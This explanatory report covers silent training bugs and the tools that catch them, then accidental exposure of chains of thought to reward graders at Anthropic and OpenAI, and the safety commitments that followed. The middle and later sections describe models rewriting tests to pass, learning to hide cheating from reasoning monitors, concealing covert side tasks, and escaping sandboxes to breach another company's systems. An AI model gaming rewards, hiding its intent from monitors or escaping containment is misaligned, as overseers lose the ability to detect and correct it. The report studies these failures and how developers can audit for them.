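The same approach can remove the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines made the two programs agree bit for bit while training a model with about 8 billion weights. Training went smoothly with either exact agreement or the usual correction for the mismatch, but with neither, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Exact agreement did not clearly beat the correction in this test, but it makes faults easier to detect because any mismatch means something is broken.

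### Rules learned from healthy runs

Some faults break a rule that every correct run obeys, for example that copies of the same weight must stay equal. Few developers write such rules down, and the software changes so quickly that handwritten rules go out of date. TrainCheck, a tool by Jiang and colleagues, instead learns the rules from example programs that work.

TrainCheck records which functions a healthy program calls and how its model and optimizer (the code that updates the weights) change. It fills in templates such as "these two values stay equal" or "this function always changes that value", and keeps the resulting rules that hold throughout the recordings. It also works out when each rule applies. For example, a layer's weights on two chips should match only if the software copied the layer to both rather than splitting it between them. TrainCheck then checks a new run against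 these rules during training.

The BLOOM-176B fault let copies of some weights drift apart. It went unnoticed for 10 days on a run that used 384 GPUs, and merging the weights and limiting the damage took another 9 days. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the fault on a small scale, TrainCheck raised an alarm at the third step, one step after the faulty code first ran. In a small model trained with the same fault for 4,000 steps, merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 4.7%.

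Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one step of the fault. It missed a run that stopped too early because the number of steps was miscalculated, and a fault confined to the code that saves checkpoints. Detectors that monitored the loss, the accuracy and the size of the corrections caught two errors in total. TrainCheck also helped find six bugs that nobody had diagnosed.

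The tool's false positive rate stayed below 2% when it learned from five or six similar programs. Users can still have many irrelevant alarms to read. In one diagnosis, 48 of 100 alarms were irrelevant, and many of those flagged the program for never using an operation that its model doesn't contain. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%, but six example programs can generate about 3,000 rules, so somebody has to choose which ones to check.

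TrainCheck can't inspect code that a compiler has optimized or code written in languages other than Python. It stores only a short fingerprint of each set of weights, which shows whether two copies differ but not whether a number is too large. It also assumes its examples are correct, so it treats a mistake that appears in all of them as normal.

### Proof that a distributed program matches the original

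A proof can cover every possible input, including those that nobody tested. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a plan for training a model across many chips computes the same thing as a simple program written for one chip.

Suppose the simple program computes ab + cd. In the distributed version, one chip computes ab, the other computes cd, and they exchange results and add them. If a bug removes the exchange, the first chip is left with ab. A test in which c is zero would still pass, but a program that compares the expressions symbolically would detect that ab and ab + cd differ. If the software instead exchanges and adds the results a second time, each chip ends up with 2(ab + cd). Wen and colleagues found this second kind of bug in the training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the model's layers were split across eight chips, some weights received eight times the right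 correction because the software added up results it had already added up.

TrainVerify applies the same reasoning to a complete training step, including the exchanges between chips and the weight updates. A large model has too many numbers to handle at once, so the tool divides the training plan into stages, proves each one correct and links the proofs. It also replaces huge tables with small ones of the same structure, with a proof that the result carries over to the full size. It verified training plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion weights and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, taking half a day at most.

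*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) disputes TrainVerify's speed, reporting that it takes days on the Llama model. The paper's own tool needed minutes on a six-core processor, but it checked plans for answering requests, which are simpler than training plans. Even a few days on ordinary processors would cost little compared with weeks of training on thousands of GPUs.

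Proof also avoids the problem of having too many combinations to test. Tests of every six-way combination can miss a fault that needs seven conditions to coincide, but a proof that covers every input can't. Lu and colleagues counted 79 bugs of the kind they target in the records of three widely used systems, so the class is not small.

The guarantee assumes that the simple program is correct. The check uses exact arithmetic, so rounding noise can't hide a bug, but it also can't find bugs in the rounding itself. It covers only the plan, not the compilers, the low-level arithmetic code or the communication software. Lu and colleagues consider verifying the whole stack impractical because these parts change quickly and often depend on vendors' closed code.

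### Compilers

The usual way to look for miscompilations is *fuzzing*, which means feeding a compiler large numbers of random programs. Testers often check the results by comparing several compilers. Researchers at the University of Utah described the best-known tool for this, Csmith, in 2011. It generates random C programs that each have only one correct result, so if the same program prints different results when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

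CompCert is a C compiler whose central stages come with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with randomly generated C programs, found no miscompilations in those stages after about six years of processor time, although it found that type of bug in every other compiler tested. The errors it did find in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. This is strong evidence that proof can remove a class of bug instead of only making it rarer.

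Nobody has a comparable proof for an AI compiler such as XLA, which has to support new chips and whose users want as much speed as possible. Fuzzing is easier to apply. According to Wen and colleagues, a tool called NNSmith generates random valid models to test AI compilers, and other tools run the same operation on different kinds of hardware and compare the results. That comparison would probably have exposed the faulty top-k operation behind Claude's dropped tokens, because the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. It is less reliable in general because it can't reveal a fault that both kinds of hardware share. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a tool called TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs, 30 of which were missed by comparing ordinary processors with GPUs.

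### The documented bugs

In the following table, only TrainCheck's success on the BLOOM bug is an experimental result. The other entries are judgments based on how each method works.

| Bug | Reference comparison | Reproducible results | TrainCheck's rules | Proof of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient accumulation** | Yes | No | No | If the simple program uses the right average |
| **BLOOM's diverging weights** | Probably | No | Yes | Probably |
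| **Sampler and trainer disagree** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Defective GPU** | Rarely | Yes, if another chip repeats the work | Sometimes | No |
| **Claude's misrouted requests** | No | Only through the live router | No | No |
| **Claude's wrong top-k results** | With the right batch size | Yes | No | No |

The gradient-accumulation bug took an average of averages. Amazon's update check tests for this type of mistake by recalculating the mean over all the tokens. TrainCheck would have had difficulty detecting the bug because it was in a popular library's default code, so the example programs TrainCheck learns from would have contained it too.

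Reproducible software would have made the top-k bug easier to detect, because the same prompt worked on one request and failed on the next. Engineers now expect some variation, so they can't treat it as evidence of a bug. If answers never varied at zero temperature, one such failure would have been enough to start an investigation.

TrainCheck would detect a defective GPU only if the error made copies of the weights differ, so it would miss errors that enter the gradient average before the update.

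The four methods do little to detect misrouted requests unless the test requests pass through the same router as users' requests. They also would not have caught the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, because that bug was in product software. Ordinary tests and direct checks were the right tools for both problems and required far less effort.

### What remains

All of these methods check a program against some idea of what it should do, and that idea can be wrong. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes *verification*, checking whether engineers built the system correctly, from *validation*, checking whether they built the right system. A proof that a grader receives exactly the text its settings specify does not help if someone chose the wrong settings. Claude Code's lower effort default would also have passed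 verification, because it worked exactly as specified.

A trained model often has no specification to check it against. As the National Academies point out, its training examples define what it should do, and no set of examples covers every situation. Formal methods can certify narrow properties of small networks but don't scale to large ones, so engineers have to rely on testing. A developer might therefore prove that it followed its training plan and still know little about the aims of the resulting model.

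Faulty hardware can also make a correct program produce wrong results. Zheng and colleagues built a system for ByteDance that reruns a failed job with exactly the same workload and data, and it dealt with 40 incidents of silent data corruption. However, the system can only be used after somebody has noticed a failure.

Much of the stack is unverified. In Amazon's tests, 27 of the 61 problems were in software that the framework depended on, which other teams release on their own schedules. Wen and colleagues also cite a study of such dependencies in which half the bugs showed up in a different component from the one that caused them. Perrow worried about this kind of interaction, and a proof about one component does not rule it out.

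The remaining obstacle is the loss of speed, which varies a great deal. Anthropic's switch to exact top-k had only a minor effect on efficiency, while the reproducible software from Thinking Machines took about 60% longer to answer. A developer could save money by using the slower code only for tests, but its tests would then run a different program from the one its customers use. Claude's top-k bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran around it, so the slower code might have passed every test while the faster code kept dropping tokens.

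## Training bugs that exposed chains of thought to the reward

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally given models' chains of thought to the software that scores the models' attempts in reinforcement learning. Both companies had intended to keep that text out of the reward because they worried that a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might stop showing what it intends.

### What a model learns when a grader reads its reasoning

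Suppose a coding model can earn full marks by disabling the tests it is meant to pass. Cheating earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average. A grader that reads the chain of thought takes off 0.9 whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat. (The numbers are made up.)

| Behavior | Reward |
|---|---|
| **Cheats and says so** | 0.1 |
| **Tries honestly** | 0.2 |
| **Cheats without saying so** | 1.0 |

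With the penalty, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, but silent cheating still earns the most. A model that happens to cheat silently a few times will therefore learn to do it more often, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o monitored a reasoning model during training on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, because the model often wrote out its plans in plain English. The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example, the model reasoned about an ordinary bug in the code, then rewrote the test so that it would always pass.

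That monitor read only the chain of thought, so a monitor that also checked the actions would have been harder to fool. OpenAI found some benefit in light pressure on the reasoning but recommended against strong pressure. It urged great caution even with light pressure, because developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

A grader can also receive the reasoning without it affecting the score. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet cell holds the right number gives the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand, but anything in the input may affect the score from a grader that is itself a language model. The share of attempts in which the reward code had access to the reasoning is therefore an upper limit on the share in which the reasoning changed the score.

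### Anthropic's three cases

The largest known case became public in April 2026 and involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to a small set of customers. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error affected only graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical problems. In some of these episodes the reward code included a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would be likely to prefer them, and the reasoning could well have affected its scores. Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausible that there was some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

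The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has since applied the 8% figure to all three models, but Anthropic reports it only for Mythos Preview.

Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller error. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for that model reports that the reward calculation included the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user had asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

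In that passage, Anthropic did not mention the larger error. A reader in February would have concluded that fewer than one in 10,000 of Opus 4.6's episodes had exposed its reasoning to the reward. If the larger error affected Opus 4.6 about as much as Mythos Preview, the true share was at least 800 times higher.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, also from February, has a similar problem. It states that Anthropic does not train models in ways that directly reward them for making their reasoning look a particular way. In April, Anthropic repeated this sentence for Mythos Preview, but added the word "generally" and described the error. Anthropic had used the February sentence in a safety argument without knowing how much reasoning its reward code could access. The sentence may still have been true, since the code may not have used much of the reasoning it received.

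The third case is older and was more a disagreement about aims than a bug. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that training also exposed Claude Opus 4's chain of thought (CoT) to oversight, apparently because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid this. Redwood cites Anthropic's pilot risk report for Opus 4 and credits Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with clarifying the matter. The February system card for Opus 4.6 fits this account. It acknowledges that parts of earlier models' training could have penalized unwanted content in their reasoning, and adds that Anthropic did not use those parts for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6.

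The penalty's effects may persist after it is removed. Early in training, Anthropic teaches each new model to imitate reasoning written by its predecessors. Anthropic says this lineage includes models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Later models could therefore inherit a habit of leaving things out, even if no grader saw their reasoning.

### OpenAI's case

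OpenAI later disclosed a similar error and showed Redwood Research an early draft of its account. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that language model graders had read the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent OpenAI models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI found the problem by building an automatic detector for training on chains of thought and running it on past training runs.

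When Redwood Research criticized Anthropic, it had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Redwood had heard that people at OpenAI were working hard on this, and it noted how willingly OpenAI's models described their intent to misbehave. Both observations were correct, but a model can be open in its reasoning even when 1.5% of it has been exposed to a grader. Outsiders who see only the finished model are unlikely to detect an exposure that small.

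### What a small audit would have found

Redwood argues that Anthropic could have prevented its errors with little effort. Anthropic describes the cause only as a technical error. In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood suggests that many groups were building training environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for preventing it across all of them.

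The argument about cost doesn't depend on that guess. Redwood proposes that somebody read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. With f as the share of faulty episodes and n as the number of samples, the formula for a direct check, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, gives:

| Case | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
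| **GPT-5.4 Thinking** | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| **Opus 4.6, smaller error** | 0.01% | 1% | 30,000 |

(Anthropic gives the last share as an upper limit, so the true chance is lower still.)

The reader must also recognize a faulty episode when it appears in the sample. If the reader overlooks half of the faulty episodes, the share of episodes that reveal the fault falls from 8% to 4%, and 100 samples still expose it 98% of the time. If the reader doesn't know that the reward code must not see the reasoning, more samples will not help. Redwood makes its estimate conditional on the reader knowing this, and the confusion over Opus 4 suggests that the condition was not trivial.

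Redwood applies the 8% to environments, whereas Anthropic's figure is for episodes. The formula uses the share of episodes, because a random audit samples episodes. Sampling one episode from each environment may be a better audit. If the error affected every episode in an environment, this audit would have exposed it, however rarely that environment came up in training.

Redwood acknowledges that random sampling is a poor way to find the smaller Opus 4.6 error, and suggests auditing the most influential parts of training, such as the end, more heavily. If all the faulty episodes fell in the last tenth of the run, they would make up 0.1% of the episodes there, and 100 random samples from that tenth would have about a 10% chance of including one. Sampling by type of task would probably work better, since all the faulty episodes involved the same kind of request.

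Software could check far more episodes than people can. Redwood's version of this check changes only the reasoning in a random set of episodes and looks at whether the score changes. Scores from language model graders vary somewhat between runs, so this test can miss a small effect. Planting a random string in the reasoning, as in the hazard analysis of a grader, would show that the text had leaked even if the score did not change. Ideally a developer would do both, because altering the reasoning helps to show whether a leak affects the score.

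Redwood, an outside observer, estimates that noticing the larger error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It concedes that the first affected model would have been the hardest to protect, because engineers may not yet have a representative sample of environments to audit. They would still have had a chance to catch the error before training Mythos Preview.

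Anthropic's February report makes the low estimate more believable. The company had given Claude Opus 4.5 its full training codebase and asked it to score every reinforcement learning environment, to find tasks that might reward power-seeking. Anthropic also checks environments before training for mismatches between the instructions and the reward, and for loopholes that a model could exploit. Since it already had a way to ask a question about every environment, asking whether the reward code had access to the reasoning would have taken very little extra work, although Opus 4.5 might have answered wrongly.

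Hindsight is a weak objection to Redwood's estimate. Critics making such estimates usually know which fault to look for, but Anthropic also had a strong hint, because it was trying to keep its reward away from the reasoning and had already found one failure to do so.

### An effect too small to measure

It is much harder to tell whether the exposure changed the models, and Anthropic's test results do not establish that it did. SHADE-Arena gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, which it must hide from a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. Anthropic suggests that such omissions may arise partly because the model imitates earlier models' reasoning and partly because it sometimes thinks aloud in its answers, which the reward does score. Both factors also apply to Opus 4.5, so they do not obviously explain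 the drop. The exposure might have contributed, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 hides information in its choice of words. It trained two versions of the model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, one on the original reasoning and one on a paraphrase of it, and the two performed about equally well. This is good evidence that the model's mathematical reasoning is readable, but a model that left its intentions out of its reasoning would pass the same test.

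The cleanest way to test the fault's effect is to repeat the training without it. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in the model's monitorability score, which measures how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that model's score had stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI also found that the grader's access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores it gave.

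Redwood Research accepts this as moderately strong evidence against a large effect, but objects that a small effect on the scores could still do damage. OpenAI had compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not. The two kinds of grader agreed with each other about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If a slight prompt change alters 3% of scores, which Redwood considers plausible, the comparison could not detect that seeing the reasoning altered 1%.

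Redwood gives an example of what might slip through. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories the model mentions a goal of gaining power, and that the grader marks it down in those cases and no others. The share of all trajectories involved is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

or 15 in a million. The review prints 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. (That figure would be right for 1% of the affected trajectories, a share Redwood uses elsewhere in the review.) The model could learn from these few cases to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same.

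The error matters because Redwood then argues that the training run may have been so large that even this tiny fraction exceeds the amount used in almost any published research on the question. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of it would be 1.5 billion tokens, and the corrected fraction would be 150 million. The correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since 150 million tokens is still a lot of training.

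This assumes that weak pressure on the reasoning adds up over many trajectories. Redwood estimates that if the standard deviation in reward caused by the reasoning is 1/10,000 of the total standard deviation, then training on N trajectories changes the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 trajectories scored on the reasoning alone. Ten million trajectories would then have the effect of a thousand. Theory predicts this for simple training methods that take small steps, and Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it, but this falls well short of showing that it holds for a frontier model.

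OpenAI ran experiments in which graders put pressure on features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and the features did not change with the amounts of training used. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading of any released model had. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the features OpenAI tested. A rare remark about a bad goal might be easier to train away than a general tone, and nobody has published an equivalent test for such remarks.

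Redwood estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. It puts the chance that the accident taught the models to suppress such remarks at about 3%, followed by a question mark. Both numbers are one reviewer's judgment and depend on trusting OpenAI. Redwood says the post would not convince a reader who assumed that the company had selected its evidence to reassure people. OpenAI's staff told Redwood they thought the scenario with the power-seeking remarks was unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

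Even in that scenario, Redwood expects the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. But developers would lose an earlier warning, the occasional remark that a model has goals it should not have. They might then release the model with too much confidence and train its successors on its outputs.

### Whether the reasoning was central to the safety case

In Anthropic's defense, its argument that these models were safe to use did not rest mainly on reading their reasoning. Redwood Research acknowledges this, and for that reason does not treat the errors as representative of how carefully Anthropic does safety work in general. Anthropic bases its assessment of Mythos Preview on how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely such an attempt is to get past monitoring and security. It also says that reading a model's reasoning is not generally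 a reliable way to find out whether the model is trying to do harm.

Both pillars still rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview could not do much complicated planning without writing it down, so a complex covert plan would probably leave visible traces. It expects that the alignment assessment would have uncovered consistent bad aims, in part because the model is bad at keeping secrets, including in its chain of thought. It also doubts that the model deliberately underperformed on certain tests, partly because it would expect the transcripts to show some related reasoning. Training pressure on the chain of thought could weaken each of these inferences. Anthropic claims only moderate confidence in this part of its case, so the damage to the overall argument is probably modest.

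Mythos Preview certainly does not write down everything that affects it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, the model suspected it was being tested but did not write this in its reasoning, according to tools that examine its internal activity. Nothing links that figure to the exposure of its chains of thought to the reward.

OpenAI relies more openly than Anthropic on monitoring chains of thought, which it lists as one of its layers of defense, along with safety training, behavioral testing and code review. An exposure of 1.5% might therefore matter more to OpenAI's safety case than a larger exposure does to Anthropic's.

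The defense also has a limit that Anthropic itself points out. While developing Mythos Preview, the company found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considers them tolerable at this level of capability, but says they reflect a standard of rigor that would be inadequate for more capable models. By Anthropic's own account, the problems were not confined to work it considered secondary, so they bear on how rigorous its other work is.

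Redwood suspects that Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models, but it does not think the accidental exposures are the main cause. It mainly suspects ordinary training on answers, which may also shape the reasoning because Claude does not distinguish strongly between the two. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit loopholes. The reasoning stopped matching what the model did in the run with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but not in the run without one. Two runs are very little evidence, but they suggest that reasoning can become misleading for more than one reason. Redwood warns that developers could focus so heavily on keeping graders away from the reasoning that they neglect the other causes.

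### A failure of ownership and checking

On the public evidence, these were not system accidents in Perrow's sense. The path from fault to harm was short and foreseeable: the reward code receives the reasoning, the score depends on it, and the model adapts. OpenAI had warned other developers about this danger in March 2025. No company has reported that several failures had to combine to cause the exposure. The Opus 4 case did not require a technical fault, since people had apparently not decided what they wanted.

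Neither company has published the faulty code, so some odd interaction between programs may have caused the larger Anthropic error. That would not make the exposure unavoidable, because engineers can check whether reasoning has reached a grader without predicting how it might get there.

A pessimist could answer that two companies with strong reasons to avoid this mistake both made it, and that an organization with hundreds of environments and a tight schedule will always have something nobody is responsible for. OpenAI's scan is the best reply so far because it doesn't rely on every team remembering the rule. Redwood thinks it's plausible that the scan will reliably solve this particular problem at OpenAI, but is less confident about similar mistakes that nobody has written a scan for. It expects those to become more common as companies hand more of their development to AI systems, because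 these systems tend to do well on whatever someone might check and seem likely to miss faults of this kind.

Perrow's idea of coupling is more useful for understanding what happened after the fault. The larger error reached three Claude models before Anthropic disclosed it, and each new model starts by imitating reasoning from older ones. References to goblins spread between OpenAI's models in a similar way, but people could see them and ask where they came from. Developers have much less to notice when a model has learned to leave something out of its reasoning.

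## What developers can promise about alignment work

A developer that has accidentally shown its graders a model's reasoning will want to promise that it won't happen again. The value of that promise depends on its wording. The developer could promise that a fault will not occur, that staff will follow a procedure, that they will find any fault above a stated size within a stated time, or that they will stop work when they find one. These promises need different evidence, and accident theories disagree about which ones a developer can honestly make.

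### Four kinds of promise

A developer can promise that a fault will not occur only with a proof, or with a design that leaves the fault no way to happen. No number of tests can support that promise, since even three million clean samples would show only that the fault probably affects fewer than one training episode in a million. Perrow would not believe it about any system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Leveson's approach allows it for a narrow rule, such as that the grader has no access to the files that hold the reasoning. Nobody can promise it about the arithmetic of a whole training run, because some defective chips fail too rarely for any practical test to find them.

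Developers can promise that staff will follow a procedure. To show that staff did, they need records that staff can't alter afterwards and someone independent to read them. This promise is compatible with every position on accidents because it doesn't guarantee a result. Perrow expected accidents even where everyone followed the rules, and the Berkeley researchers admired crews who knew when to depart from them.

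*Staff will find faults above a stated size within a stated time.* Suppose they read r random episodes a day, and a fault affects a share f of all episodes. They need about 3/f samples for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, which takes

t ≈ 3 / (f × r) days

Reading 100 episodes a day would reveal a leak as large as Mythos Preview's (8%) in about nine hours, and one as large as GPT-5.4 Thinking's (1.5%) in two days. A leak affecting 0.01% of episodes would take 300 days to find. A developer could therefore promise to find any leak that affects at least 1% of episodes within three days, provided the readers recognize leaks. The developer could test this by planting leaks and counting how many the readers catch. The promise is compatible with Perrow's theory because it assumes that faults will occur, but it is useful only if a leak does no lasting harm in three days.

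A developer can promise that work will stop when staff find a fault. Drills, a tested shutdown mechanism, and a record of stopping work despite losses to the company can support this promise. It makes sense where coupling is loose, as in a training run that can resume from a checkpoint. It is worth little if staff are bad at finding faults.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic committed to in 2026

In 2026, leading AI companies configured or contained some evaluations so badly that models under test broke into real organizations' systems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Several of the commitments below followed these incidents.

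On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

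Most of OpenAI's training safety guidelines are promises about procedure. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the steps. Someone other than the safety case's main author writes a dissent after looking for flaws in the case, and the training team must respond. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the case, staff must start the plan for pausing every run that depends on that case.

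The Berkeley researchers would approve of the dissent, because they valued several interpretations of the same event. The vetoes are less like those on an aircraft carrier, because people at the top hold them, so an engineer who notices strange numbers still has to persuade one of those people. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to technical staff and the board.

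The guidelines also tell developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, supports the rule with figures from a small experimental run that trained on the chain of thought. The share of reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout.

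As written, the rule about graders is a practice that staff should follow. OpenAI could make a stronger promise by preventing graders from accessing the reasoning, or by publishing how large a leak its automatic scan would detect and how quickly. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to models already in use.

Some of OpenAI's other promises have time limits. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring software flagging a model's actions. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the monitored models need to produce output. A newer control stops further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to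 IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A dangerous action should therefore last about an hour at most after the software first flags it.

The company has some evidence that it can do this. It tested its new monitoring on the records of its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their *sandbox* (a sealed-off computing environment), more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That test had the benefit of hindsight, but in September a model in training actually found a way onto the internet. The software flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家 adds that OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

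The hour starts only when the software raises a concern, so there is no deadline for anything it misses. The software looks for misbehavior by models, and a wrong average in the loss or a defective GPU would not trigger it. These deadlines therefore do not cover silent errors in the training stack.

Good monitoring results for one model may not carry over to the next. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases but expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve. Better pretraining lets a model solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' outputs can give it more control over what it writes. A developer that promised to find hidden misbehavior within an hour would need new evidence for each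 model.

Anthropic's commitments are less specific about time. In its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This is evidence that the company can stop work, although a past pause doesn't oblige it to pause again. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. The new version relies on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and it drops an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Cheng also noticed that the roadmap, which is supposed to list some of the company's highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment.

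OpenAI has been rewriting its main safety policy too, as its models approach the thresholds in the old one. The policy dates largely from 2023 and there are good reasons to revise it, but a promise to follow a procedure is weak if the company can change the procedure when it becomes inconvenient. Legal duties are harder to drop, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Regulators can compare that framework with the company's conduct.

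### What an outsider can check

Most of these commitments concern things that happen inside the company:

| Commitment | Kind of promise | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's graders don't see the reasoning** | Procedure | Very little without samples of what the graders received |
| **Each senior reviewer can veto a run** | Procedure | Very little without internal records |
| **A run pauses if nobody answers a priority alert** | Stopping | Very little without a drill |
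| **OpenAI publishes postmortems of serious incidents** | Procedure | Whether one appears, if the incident is already known |
| **OpenAI holds back models that fall short** | Stopping | Whether the model comes out, but not the reason |
| **Anthropic publishes a safety roadmap** | Procedure | Which goals it contains |

OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to act without permission. A canceled release is fairly good evidence because it costs money and everyone can see it. The 11-day halt probably cost money too, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for it. A pause may also have nothing to do with a fault. Anthropic said its six-week delay in pretraining new models was independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

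Outside assessors can check more if the company gives them access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims, one of which is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo can see training data and records of changes made during training, so if a grader was given the models' reasoning, Apollo might find out. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

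None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is odd, because an outsider with access to records can verify a promise to follow a procedure more easily than any other kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but these agreements give them much less.

In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring despite having limited access, with each sending one researcher for three weeks in the summer. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

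### When AI systems do the engineering

Developers increasingly have AI systems write, test and review the software on which these promises depend. The number of faults that get through in a month is roughly

U = C × f × m

where C is the number of changes to the software, f the share that contain a fault, and m the share of faults that reviewers miss. If AI systems triple the number of changes and halve the share of faults that reviewers miss, each change is safer, but 50% more faults get through. A developer that reports only on the quality of its reviews would miss this.

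There is good evidence that AI systems can lower m. A newer Claude model found the Claude Code caching bug that people and an older model had missed. AI systems can also check far more than people can, since no human team could read every transcript of a large training run within minutes. OpenAI's guidelines call for agents to find and repair faulty training environments, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continually try to break out of its sandboxes.

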